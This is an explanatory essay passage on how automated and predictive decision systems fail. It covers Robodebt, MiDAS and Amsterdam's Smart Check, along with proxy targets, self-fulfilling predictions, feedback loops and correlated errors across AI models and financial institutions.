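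Each recognised parent receives at least €30,000, and the average is about €40,400. The total had passed €1.7 billion by the end of 2025, according to government answers published by the Dutch senate (Eerste Kamer, 2026). Parents were still submitting claims for additional damage in mid-2026.

### MiDAS

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency switched on MiDAS, a $47 million system that could decide without human involvement that a claimant had committed fraud. When records conflicted, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire, and it could treat a missing reply as grounds for finding fraud. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* reports that, because of a data import fault, the system often accused people without all the information it needed. Some innocent people faced fines of tens of thousands of dollars, according to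 FOX 17 (2016).

MiDAS classified 53,633 cases as fraud in under two years. The state later reviewed 22,427 of them and found no fraud in 20,965, or 93%, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). This is the best measurement of error in any of the three cases, but it does not cover every accusation. The state then began reviewing about 28,000 more and had reversed 47.5% of those examined by May 2017, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). If that rate held for the whole second group, about two-thirds of the accusations in both groups combined were wrong.

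The number of fraud findings jumped as soon as MiDAS started, which should have been a warning. Yet according to an article in the AI Incident Database, the agency did not require employees to review the findings until shortly before the state auditor published a highly critical report. By then, MiDAS had run for nearly two years without active human oversight. In 2022, Michigan agreed to pay $20 million to settle a class action, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*.

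During the pandemic, MiDAS had the opposite weakness. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023) told auditors that nobody had programmed the system to detect fraud in certain emergency claims, such as those supported by false documents. Written rules cover only the situations people thought of when writing them, and emergency benefits were new. Michigan therefore needed a way to detect fraud as well as a way to avoid accusing innocent people.

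### How the errors stayed hidden

All three governments made citizens prove their innocence. Under Robodebt, the department asked people to document earnings from up to five years earlier, although its website had told them to keep payslips for six months. It left the compliance team's phone number off its letters to push people online, and some letters went to old addresses. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact. By late January 2017, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 76% of those in the online scheme.

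An agency that treats silence as an admission can look very accurate. Suppose it writes to 1,000 people who owe nothing. As in the pilots, 400 respond, and all of them clear themselves. The agency issues debts to the other 600, and 12 of them appeal to a tribunal and win. It can then report that 98% of its debts have stood, even though all 600 were wrong.

Appeals corrected individual errors without exposing the pattern behind them. Members of Australia's Administrative Appeals Tribunal repeatedly ruled that averaging could not prove a debt. According to the Royal Commission, the department fixed each person's case as directed but otherwise ignored the rulings. It did not appeal to the tribunal's higher level, where a loss would have been harder to ignore. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so one person's lawyer could not easily learn that others had won. When a woman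 named Masterton took her case to the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated her debt as zero, hoping to end the case before the court could rule on averaging.

Michigan had similar evidence from its auditor, who found that only 8% of appeals ended with the fraud finding upheld, according to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). The auditor also found that the agency had failed to notify people properly, which kept some from appealing in time.

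The agency could have tested whether its accusations were generally sound by investigating 20 of them chosen at random. Appeals alone couldn't settle this, because an official could reasonably have objected that innocent people are the most likely to appeal, so the 8% was weak evidence about everyone else. If only 5% of all accusations were wrong, the chance of finding five or more errors in a random sample of 20 would be about 0.3%. In the group where the state later found a 93% error rate, a sample that size would typically have contained about 19 errors. Checking so few files costs almost nothing, but it works only if the investigators look for new evidence instead of rereading what the system produced.

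Officials had financial and political reasons not to check whether their systems were wrongly accusing people. The Australian government expected to save $1.7 billion over five years from the package that included Robodebt, and most of this depended on averaging past earnings without paying staff to investigate. In Michigan, a state fund made up mostly of fines from fraud claims grew from $3.1 million in 2011 to $155 million, and legislators voted to use $10 million of it to balance the budget. Dutch politicians wanted the tax office to be tough on fraud.

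Robodebt was expected to save the Australian government money, but it cost more than $2.4 billion, according to The New Daily (2026). Much of that cost came years later, under a different government, and the officials who chose the scheme did not pay it.

### Amsterdam tests a model and drops it

Amsterdam's Smart Check was a learned model built to flag welfare applications that deserved investigation. A 2025 investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw found that, on past cases, an early version wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch ones. The developers reduced this gap by reweighting the training cases, and the city tried the model on live applications in 2023. In that trial, it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than other applicants, and women more often than men. It was also no better than the city's caseworkers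 at finding applications worth investigating, so Amsterdam abandoned it.

The live trial was essential because the corrected model had looked acceptable on old data. The comparison with caseworkers also mattered, because it showed that Smart Check offered no gain in accuracy to offset its faults. The city still needs to measure the caseworkers' mistakes by the same standard, since dropping Smart Check did not make them fair.

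Australia had also run pilots, which showed that most people did not respond and so would probably get an averaged debt, but the department went ahead anyway. Amsterdam stopped because its results were bad. That was probably easier because the city did not yet depend on the model, whereas Australia had already included Robodebt's savings in its budget.

### Would more capable AI prevent this?

Government lawyers spotted the flaw in Robodebt in 2014, but the department lacked a reason to act on their advice. Bill Browne argues in The Point's *AI has been a flimsy excuse for government laziness, underfunding and secrecy* (2026) that even an early version of ChatGPT could spot the flaw. He is probably right, but a more capable system would not necessarily have given the department a reason to act.

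Greater accuracy would still help a lot, depending on how the government uses the output. Suppose that 1% of a million benefit recipients commit fraud, and that a model catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging only 1% of honest people. It would flag 9,000 fraudsters and 9,900 honest people, fewer in total than the 20,000 files Australian officers used to review each year. Nearly half of the investigations would uncover fraud. The model would be excellent for choosing whom to investigate, and an agency that refused to use it would waste time investigating the wrong people. But if the agency sent a penalty notice to everyone flagged, it would punish more innocent people than guilty ones.

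The same model could also make investigation cheaper by reading payslips, contacting employers and answering claimants' questions at any hour. That would weaken the main argument for Robodebt's design, that individual checks cost too much. But a government could just as easily use the model to send more notices. Sill (2026) similarly writes in *Government agencies must be held responsible for negative outcomes* that AI can free staff for complex cases, but that a benefits system that wrongly marks applications as suspicious can delay help for people who need it.

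Automated decisions may become more opaque. Robodebt's arithmetic was simple, yet recipients could not work out where their debts came from because the notices did not explain them. Even the agency may not know why a learned model flagged someone, and a language model's fluent explanation may not give the real reason. Officials can also cite AI in place of evidence. Browne describes how Tasmanian officials, when the number of jobs promised by a hotel developer was questioned, consulted Microsoft's Copilot and deemed the figure "reasonable". It is unclear how a general chatbot could have checked it.

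The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) proposed remedies that apply to any type of system. It recommended that agencies explain automated decisions in plain language, offer a clear route to review and let independent experts examine the rules and algorithms. It also recommended that the tribunal's successor publish important first-level decisions, which would let claimants and lawyers see when an error recurs. Finally, it asked the government to consider a new legal framework for automated decisions and a body to audit them. The government accepted all the recommendations at least in principle but committed only to considering these two, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*.

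In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Terry Carney doubts that such reforms go far enough. Carney is a former tribunal member whose legal criticism of averaging helped persuade another member to reject it in 2018. He thinks the reforms protect individual rights better and might help with systemic harm, but do little about its deeper structural causes. Robodebt supports his doubts, because claimants could already appeal, and often won, but the department kept sending notices to others.

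## How can an accurate prediction lead to a bad decision?

Robodebt and MiDAS harmed people by getting the facts about them wrong, but accurate predictions can also do harm. A model may accurately predict something other than what the institution cares about, or show which outcomes usually accompany a choice rather than what the choice would change. Decisions based on a prediction can also hide its mistakes or make it come true. Ordinary accuracy tests can miss all of these problems.

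### The wrong target

Many American health systems offer extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex health needs. They cannot afford this for everyone, so they use risk scores to choose who gets it. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined a widely used scoring algorithm at a large academic hospital, using data on 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients. The hospital automatically selected patients for the extra care if their scores were in the top 3%, and asked doctors to consider others with above-average scores.

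The algorithm predicted the cost of each patient's care in the coming year about equally well for Black and White patients. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, actual costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But the hospital wanted to find patients with the greatest health needs, and cost is only a proxy for need, a stand-in that is easier to measure. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The likely reasons include worse access to care and less trust in doctors.

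A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a White patient to get the same score, even though the algorithm did not use race as an input. At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. When Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the gap disappeared, the Black share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* points out that the algorithm would have passed a conventional validity check because it predicted cost well.

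The fix is to predict something closer to need. Obermeyer and colleagues trained several new models on the same hospital's data, changing only what each model predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the patients ranked in the top 3% when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. The chronic-conditions model was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients (its top 3% accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the cost model), which matters only if that is the aim.

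Even health need is a proxy, because the hospital wants to help the patients who would benefit most, and these may not be the sickest. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) give the example of a student who is very likely to drop out because he is about to move to another city. A model may predict this correctly, but extra tutoring will not keep him at the school. To decide which students to tutor, the school needs to know whose outcomes tutoring would change.

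### What a choice reveals and what it changes

A conditional forecast gives the chance of one event if another happens. People easily mistake it for a causal forecast, which gives the chance of an event if somebody *makes* the other happen. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of the Democratic Party asking an AI forecaster for its chances of winning the presidency with Gavin Newsom or Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez as the nominee. The AI gives Ocasio-Cortez a 90% chance and Newsom 50%. Its forecast assumes that socialists do better in hard times, so her nomination would probably mean that the economy was in crisis and voters blamed the Republicans. Yet Newsom might be the stronger candidate whatever the state of the economy, in which case nominating Ocasio-Cortez because of the forecast would lower the party's chances.

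The following invented figures would produce exactly those forecasts.

| Nominee | Chance of a crisis, given this nominee | Chance of winning in a crisis | Chance of winning without one | Conditional forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ocasio-Cortez | 90% | 95% | 45% | 90% |
| Newsom | 6% | 97% | 47% | 50% |

Newsom's chance of winning is two points higher whether or not there is a crisis. Nominating Ocasio-Cortez would not cause a crisis, so a party that chose her because of the 40-point gap would lower its chance of winning. If the chance of a crisis is 20%, the party would win 57% of the time with Newsom and 55% with Ocasio-Cortez.

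The conditional forecasts are still correct, and useful to people who don't control the nomination. An investor who hears that Ocasio-Cortez has won the nomination should raise their estimate of a Democratic victory to 90%, because the news is a sign of a crisis.

*Introducing Decision Forecasts* describes what happened when FutureSearch asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 about a law to pause the training of the most advanced AI. The model put the chance of an AI disaster costing over $1 billion at 62% if the United States passed such a law in 2026, and 8% if it did not. The first figure was higher because the model predicted that Congress would pass the law only after a severe shock, which would probably come with heavy damage. A legislator who saw only the two percentages could easily misread them as a prediction that the pause itself would cause disasters.

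FutureSearch added causal forecasts to its product after Scott Alexander sent it a draft of the Astral Codex Ten essay. The company tells its AI forecaster to imagine being in the room with the person deciding, and to forecast the outcome under each option while letting the rest of the world react realistically. FutureSearch thinks this works when one particular person is deciding, that person supplies the background, the decision is soon, and it is hard to reverse. Otherwise the forecaster starts reasoning about how the decision came about. A foundation considering a grant usually meets all four conditions, but a vote in Congress does not. FutureSearch admits that it has no general solution and that it did not fix the AI pause example.

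There is little evidence that these causal forecasts are accurate. FutureSearch, which sells them, relies mainly on its impression that the AI's written reasoning is sound. A good record on ordinary questions doesn't show that the causal forecasts are accurate, because a foundation either makes a grant or does not, so at most one of the two forecasts (with the grant and without it) can ever be scored. A foundation could test the forecasts by funding a random half of its borderline applications. Suppose the AI predicts that a grant raises a project's chance of success from 30% to 50%. With 100 funded and 100 unfunded projects, the foundation could measure the real difference to within about 13 percentage points. That is precise enough to distinguish a 20-point effect from no effect, but not from a 10-point effect.

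### Outcomes that nobody sees

Suppose a bank uses a model to score 1,000 loan applicants, lends to the 500 who look safest and rejects the rest. Of the borrowers, 475 repay, so the bank concludes that the model is right 95% of the time. But it has checked only half of the model's predictions, because its records can't show whether the rejected applicants would have repaid. If 90% of them would have repaid, the model was wrong about 450 of them and its accuracy over all applicants is 52.5%. If 20% would have repaid, its accuracy is 87.5%.

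Accuracy looks too high here because no one finds out which rejections were mistaken. The same problem arises when a court detains someone who would have committed no crime, or an employer turns away someone who would have done the job well. Wang and colleagues note that the lender Upstart has repayment data only for people who got loans, and that the hiring company HireVue trains its models on people whom employers have already hired. Missing outcomes can also make a model look worse than it is on some measures. Accepted borrowers resemble one another more than the applicants did, so they are harder to rank, which may lower the model's AUROC.

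A bank can learn whether rejected applicants would have repaid by lending to a few of them chosen at random. Suppose it makes 20 such loans, earning €1,000 on each one repaid and losing €4,000 on each default. If 90% of rejected applicants would repay, the bank can expect to earn €10,000 on the trial and discover that it could have made €250,000 by lending to all 500. If only 20% would repay, it can expect to lose €60,000 but gain good evidence that the model's rejections are correct. A court cannot release dangerous defendants as an experiment. But where courts assign cases to judges at random, researchers can learn from the more lenient judges, who release some people whom stricter judges would have detained.

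Sometimes the data don't show what would have happened without the usual treatment. Wang and colleagues describe a model for predicting hospital readmission that rated patients with asthma as lower-risk because they were more likely to go to intensive care, where better treatment reduced their risk. The prediction was accurate only while this practice continued. If a hospital had used the model to decide who could do without intensive care, these patients would have lost the treatment that reduced their risk.

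### Patrols that follow past patrols

Missing outcomes do more damage when an institution keeps updating its model with the outcomes it sees. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses a city with one police officer and two areas. Each day the officer visits one area, chosen with probability proportional to the number of crimes recorded there so far, and records any crime found. A visit uncovers a crime 10% of the time in one area and 11% in the other.

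A split in proportion to crime would send the officer to the second area on about 52% of days, but Ensign and colleagues prove that the system eventually sends the officer there every day. More visits produce more records, which lead to more visits, while crime in the first area goes unrecorded. Even if the two areas had identical crime rates, the split would settle at a level that depended on chance and on the number of crimes in the original records, rather than reliably at half and half.

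They also ran simulations based on drug-crime data from Oakland, California. A proportionate split between the two areas with the most recorded incidents would have sent 56.7% of patrols to the busier one, but the simulated system sent all of them there. Including crimes that residents reported reduced the error but did not eliminate it.

Their fix is to discard some records from heavily patrolled areas. Suppose two areas have the same crime rate, but the first gets 90 of every 100 patrols and the second gets 10. If 10% of patrols find a crime, the police record nine crimes in the first area and one in the second. Randomly discarding 90% of the first area's records and 10% of the second's leaves an average of 0.9 from each, which correctly shows that the rates are equal.

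These results come from mathematics and simulation, so they show only what could happen in a city. The model also assumes that officers and residents record crime at its true rate everywhere and that patrols do not deter crime. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that crime reporting is uneven and that their fix might fail as a result.

### Retraining on outcomes the model has changed

In Ensign and colleagues' model, patrols affect how much crime is recorded but not how much occurs. A performative prediction changes the outcome because people act on it. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that charges a high interest rate to a borrower it considers risky. The higher payments make the borrower more likely to default.

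Institutions usually respond to changing outcomes by retraining their model on newer data. Perdomo and colleagues write this as

$$\theta_{t+1}=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta_t)}\,\ell(Z;\theta)$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the current model, $\mathcal{D}(\theta_t)$ is the distribution of cases and outcomes that arises when people act on that model, and $\ell$ is the error on one case. The next model, $\theta_{t+1}$, has the lowest average error on those outcomes. But once the bank adopts the new model, the outcomes change again. A model is *performatively stable* if it is the best fit to the outcomes it produces, so retraining gives the same model.

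One of their mathematical examples can be recast as a bank that lends to equal numbers of risky and safe borrowers. Without predictions, 65% of the risky borrowers and 35% of the safe ones would default. The bank raises interest rates for borrowers when the model predicts that more than 50% of their group will default, and every four points above 50% push another 1% of the group into default. It lowers rates when the prediction is below 50%, and every four points below prevent another 1% from defaulting.

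The first model, fitted to the old data, predicts that 65% of risky borrowers will default, but 68.75% do. The retrained model predicts 68.75%, and about 69.7% default. With further retraining, the predicted and actual rates converge on 70%. At this stable point, the Brier score is 0.21 (lower is better).

But the stable model is not the most accurate one. Suppose the bank used a model that predicted 80% for risky borrowers and 20% for safe ones. The default rates would move to 72.5% and 27.5%, so the predictions would be too extreme. The model's Brier score would still be better than the stable model's, at 0.205, because using it would make defaults in both groups more predictable. Retraining would always replace this model, since a prediction of 72.5% fits the resulting data better than 80% does.

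The most accurate model is not necessarily the best for people either. The 80% model scores better because it drives more of the risky borrowers into default. If the bank cares about that harm, it has to include the harm in what it minimises.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining leads to a stable point close to the optimum if outcomes respond only mildly to the model and the measure of error meets certain mathematical conditions. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) note in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that a stable model can be far from optimal when outcomes respond more strongly, and develop methods for finding the optimum directly. Retraining may also never reach a stable point. If every driver follows a navigation app, a forecast of a traffic jam on one road keeps that road clear. The app then retrains on the clear road and forecasts no jam, so everyone takes that road and causes one.

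The same could happen with forecasts of world events, for example if a widely trusted prediction that a bank would fail led its customers to withdraw their money. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) lists methods for handling such feedback as future work.

### A medical model that harms patients and scores better

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of how a self-fulfilling prediction can be fatal in medicine. A hospital wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of the side effects. It decides to treat only the patients with the longest predicted survival, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws treatment from the patients who would benefit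 most.

Suppose 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones. Radiotherapy raises the number who survive for six months from 55 to 60 in the slow-growing group and from 15 to 40 in the fast-growing group.

| Who gets radiotherapy | Survivors, slow-growing | Survivors, fast-growing | All survivors | Model's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone (the old policy) | 60 | 40 | 100 | 0.60 |
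| Slow-growing tumours only | 60 | 15 | 75 | 0.74 |
| Fast-growing tumours only | 55 | 40 | 95 | 0.58 |

The hospital's new policy causes 25 more deaths, but the model's AUROC rises from 0.60 to 0.74 because the patients it ranked lowest now die more often. Treating only the fast-growing tumours would have prevented 20 of those deaths and lowered the AUROC. A hospital that monitored only AUROC would therefore prefer the policy that led to more deaths.

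A calibration check would at first detect the change, because the model gave patients with fast-growing tumours a 40% chance of survival and only 15% now survive. But if the hospital then retrains the model, the new one will correctly predict 15%. It will be calibrated, performatively stable and better at ranking patients, but the hospital will still be withholding treatment from the wrong patients.

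A helpful model can also appear inaccurate. If a model identifies people at high risk of a heart attack and doctors prevent many of those attacks, its predictions will look worse. A hospital might then abandon a model that saves lives, which would be undertrust. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated on old data and remains calibrated in use, without retraining, it has not improved treatment. Either doctors are treating the same patients as before, or the treatment makes no difference to the patients whose treatment changed. Their proofs cover a simplified case in which doctors previously treated everyone or no one and the model uses a single yes-or-no feature. But their simulations, which did not assume unusual treatment effects, also produced harmful models with rising AUROCs.

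They argue that the best test is to give the model to randomly chosen clinicians and compare their patients' outcomes with those of the other clinicians' patients. A similar test is to withhold predictions for randomly chosen patients. Developers can also predict each patient's outcome both with and without treatment. In the example, these predictions would show that radiotherapy raises survival by 5 percentage points for slow-growing tumours and 25 for fast-growing ones. Such predictions require good evidence about the effects of treatment, which a hospital's ordinary records may not provide.

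### The case against predictive optimization

Wang, Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan think that problems like these undermine a whole class of systems, which they call "predictive optimization". These systems use machine learning to predict an individual's future, and decisions about that person are then based on the prediction. The class includes COMPAS, which American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again, but not Robodebt, because its rule didn't predict anything.

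Their argument draws on seven flaws in these systems. Three cover most of the problems above: good predictions may not lead to good decisions, the target may be a poor proxy, and the training data may not match the people the system is used on. The other four are that people's lives are hard to predict, that errors fall unequally on different groups, that those affected have no good way to challenge a decision, and that people change their behaviour to suit the system. For example, officials once considered allocating donated kidneys by how many years of life each patient would gain. They rejected the idea partly because patients whose kidneys failed at a younger age would have been more likely to get a transplant, which would have weakened patients' incentive to look after their kidneys.

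Wang and colleagues conclude that such systems are illegitimate by default. They argue that developers should have to show how a system avoids the flaws, rather than leaving critics to show that it does harm, as happens now. To support this, they examined eight important systems and found at least partial evidence of all seven flaws in each. However, partial evidence can come from a similar system or from their own reasoning, and all seven findings for one life-insurance tool are of this kind. Their findings show that the flaws are widespread, but not how often they outweigh a system's benefits.

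One reply is that human judgement has most of the same faults. A loan officer never learns whether rejected applicants would have repaid. A doctor who withholds treatment from patients expected to die will see many of them die and may conclude that the decision was right. Long before they had software, police officers returned to places where they had made arrests. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that human decisions are inconsistent, costly and biased, and that officials rarely test whether written rules achieve their purpose.

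Obermeyer and colleagues' data offer some support for this reply. Doctors made most of the final decisions about who entered the hospital's programme, and 19.2% of enrolled patients were Black. That share would have been 18.3% if patients with similar scores had been chosen at random, and 26.9% if the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions had been chosen at each score level. The doctors corrected little of the bias, and a model with a better target would have corrected much more. However, the algorithm had influenced which patients the doctors considered, so this is not a clean test of unaided judgement.

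Wang and colleagues cite a study in which people with little or no expertise in criminal justice predicted reoffending as accurately as COMPAS did. That is a good reason not to pay for a complicated tool, but it also suggests that the predictions would be no more accurate if people made them instead.

It is reasonable to require developers to justify their systems for decisions as serious as detention, but anyone who proposes replacing a model with officials or written rules should have to meet the same standard. Wang and colleagues nearly accept this when they say that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative would cause other serious harms. For scarce goods such as college places and research grants, one alternative they suggest is a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard. A lottery would also help with missing outcomes, because it would admit some people a model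 would have rejected, and we could then see how they did.

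## What happens when many institutions rely on the same few models?

A loan officer who consistently misjudges certain applicants affects one branch, but if every bank uses the same model, its errors affect applicants at all of them, and a person it wrongly rejects can't turn to another bank. This situation is called a monoculture: many decision-makers rely on the same model, or on different models that make similar mistakes. No institution can detect the resulting harm by testing only its own accuracy, because the harm depends on whether others are making the same mistakes at the same time.

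### Why shared errors do not cancel

As with Zillow's house valuations, forecasters' errors tend to cancel out if they are independent. Suppose 25 people each forecast a quantity with a typical error of 10 points. If their errors are independent, their average has a typical error of 2 points (10 divided by the square root of 25). If the errors of any two people have a correlation of 0.5, the average has a typical error of 7.2 points, and adding more forecasters cannot reduce it below about 7.1.

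In general, take *N* forecasts whose errors all have variance σ² and whose pairwise correlation is *r*. The effective number of forecasters is the number of independent ones whose average would be equally good:

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{N}\bigl(1+(N-1)r\bigr)=\frac{\sigma^2}{N_{\text{eff}}}\quad\Rightarrow\quad N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)r}$$

However large *N* gets, this never exceeds 1/*r*. At a correlation of 0.5, a million forecasters are worth no more than two independent ones.

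### Do different AI models make the same mistakes?

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. By the formula, the three models are equivalent to 3/(1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.2, independent forecasters. (Spiro gives 1.3, which is the value the formula approaches as more such models are added.) Spiro concludes that the three are in effect a single oracle with some noise.

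That conclusion is too strong, because much of the correlation is mechanical. Each model's error is its forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for both. When an event happens, both errors are negative or zero, and when it doesn't, both are positive or zero. If two people picked random numbers between 0 and 1 as forecasts for events that happen half the time, their errors would have a correlation of 0.75. Three such people would also count as 1.2 forecasters, although their forecasts are unrelated. Two ideal forecasters who knew the exact chance of every event would have a correlation of 1 without either making a mistake. The figure of 0.77 is therefore a poor measure of how similarly the models reason. Spiro contrasts it with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among people, but those come from a different paper and different questions.

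All three models overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared fault. But the models are old and had no search tools.

Spiro also tested whether the models' bias had spread to people, using 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT launched in November 2022. After adjusting for the crowd's movement towards the truth, Metaculus forecasts moved about 2% of the way towards the models' answers (confidence interval −3% to 7%). The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size. It also compared forecasts from just before the launch with the first ones after January 2023, when presumably few people were using AI to forecast, so it provides almost no evidence about what happens now.

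Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), who work for the forecasting company Mantic, avoid the mechanical problem in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* by comparing the forecasts themselves. They gave newer models retrieved news and tested them on 113 Metaculus questions. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 gave forecasts close to Gemini 3 Pro's, while Grok 4 and a model that Mantic had trained for forecasting differed more. On a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect forecasts score 100, mixing GPT-5 with Gemini gained at most 0.6 points over the better of the two. Adding the Mantic-trained model gained about 2.7 points. Grok 4 ranked only third in accuracy on its own, but removing it from the best combination of five forecasts lowered the score by 1.7 points, while removing GPT-5 or Gemini lowered it by less than 0.1. The paper gives no confidence intervals, so the order of these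 results matters more than the exact figures.

Forecasters who all get better will also get more alike, so agreement is not always a fault. Agreement on wrong answers is more worrying. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions and found that those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of them. Besides shared errors, weak members can also make a vote less accurate, as probably happened with the full team of FutureEval bots.

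Consulting more copies of the same model adds very little information. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which ten copies of a small Llama model bet against one another on factual questions. Their errors had a correlation of 0.70, so the ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. The market was right 67.6% of the time, no better than one copy alone (70.2%), and using 40 copies did not help. Across four different model families, the correlation fell to 0.40, which would make ten forecasters equivalent to 2.2 independent ones.

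Begin and colleagues trace part of the problem to preference training, in which developers train a model to give answers that people or other models rate more highly. In one family of models, this training raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80. Giving the copies different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 with no detectable loss of accuracy. However, all the questions came from a test of popular misconceptions, on which models are especially likely to fail together, and none was about the future.

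### When the best choice for each firm is worse for all

Shared errors can do harm even when nothing unusual happens. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) consider two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own recruiter or with a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms choose in random order, and each hires its highest-ranked candidate who is still available. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under fairly general conditions, at some level of accuracy each firm does best to use the algorithm whatever the other does, yet both would hire better people if neither used it.

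A simpler example gives the same result. Suppose one candidate in a large pool is outstanding. The algorithm ranks this candidate first 70% of the time, and a recruiter does 50% of the time. When either fails to, the candidate ends up far down the list. The recruiters' mistakes are independent of each other and of the algorithm's. The table gives a firm's chance of hiring the outstanding candidate.

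| | Other firm uses the algorithm | Other firm uses a recruiter |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses the algorithm | 35% | 52.5% |
| Firm uses a recruiter | 32.5% | 37.5% |

The algorithm is better in both columns, so both firms adopt it. One of them then hires the outstanding candidate 70% of the time, or 35% for each firm. If each firm used its own recruiter instead, the first would find the candidate half the time, and the second would have a 50% chance whenever the first failed. The total would be 75%, or 37.5% for each firm. With the algorithm, the second firm has no such extra chance, because it chooses from the same list that led the first firm to miss the candidate.

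This happens only when the algorithm finds the candidate between about 67% and 75% of the time. Above that range, both firms would be better off sharing the algorithm, and below it, a firm whose competitor used the algorithm would do better with its own recruiter. The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples are also small. In one with three candidates, the firms lose about 4% of the value of their hires, and in one with three firms, each firm's average falls from 0.552 to 0.551.

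*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026; the 2021 paper is by Jon Kleinberg) studies a more general version of the model, with any number of firms and sources of advice. It proves that when each firm chooses its advice selfishly, the total value of the people hired is still at least half of the best achievable. The proof requires every source to be more likely to rank any two candidates correctly than incorrectly. If a source can be badly biased, for instance by usually ranking the better of two candidates lower, there is no such lower limit.

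### Mortgage ratings before 2008

Finance had monocultures long before language models. In the years before 2008, banks pooled thousands of mortgages and sold claims on the pool in layers. The lowest layer took the first losses, and the top layer lost money only if a large share of borrowers defaulted. Rating agencies rated the top layers triple-A, their highest rating, and investors worldwide relied on that rating.

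The rating depended on default correlation, the tendency of borrowers to default together. A popular way to model this was the Gaussian copula. It gives each borrower *j* a score

$$Z_j=\sqrt{\rho}\,U+\sqrt{1-\rho}\;\xi_j$$

where *U* is a factor that all borrowers share, such as the state of the housing market, ξ is the borrower's own luck, and ρ is the correlation. Both are drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the borrower defaults if the score falls below a cut-off. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) now uses the same formula to describe how language models err together.

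Suppose each borrower in a very large pool has a 5% chance of default, and the top layer is safe unless more than 20% default.

| Correlation ρ | Chance that more than 20% default |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | About 1 in 9,000 |
| 0.10 | About 1 in 270 |
| 0.30 | About 1 in 23 |

The average default rate is 5% in every row, so an analyst who checked only that figure would see no difference between the rows. Estimates of the correlation came largely from years when American house prices had not fallen nationwide. When prices did fall nationwide, borrowers across the country defaulted together. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded.

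The formula was only one cause. The agencies' customers were the banks selling the securities, which gave the agencies a reason to give generous ratings, and many lenders had not checked borrowers' incomes. But the damage spread so far because many institutions had relied on similar assessments. Kleinberg and Raghavan quote the legal scholars Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale, who compared the "converging methods of credit assessment" to a single crop that one pest can destroy.

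### The quantitative funds of August 2007

In the second week of August 2007, several hedge funds that chose shares by computer suddenly lost large sums, although the stock market as a whole moved much less. Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo later simulated how a simple strategy of the kind these funds used would have performed that week. It bought shares that had recently done badly and bet against those that had done well. The simulated strategy lost nearly 7% in three days, then regained most of that on the fourth.

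They think one or more large funds had to sell quickly, though they could not confirm this without the funds' private records. Other funds held many of the same shares because they had used similar methods. The sales pushed those prices down, so the other funds took losses and sold too, and prices fell further. The quick recovery suggests that the funds' predictions about the shares had not suddenly become wrong. A fund with a good model could still lose heavily because its competitors had similar models, and a fund that sold on the third day missed the recovery.

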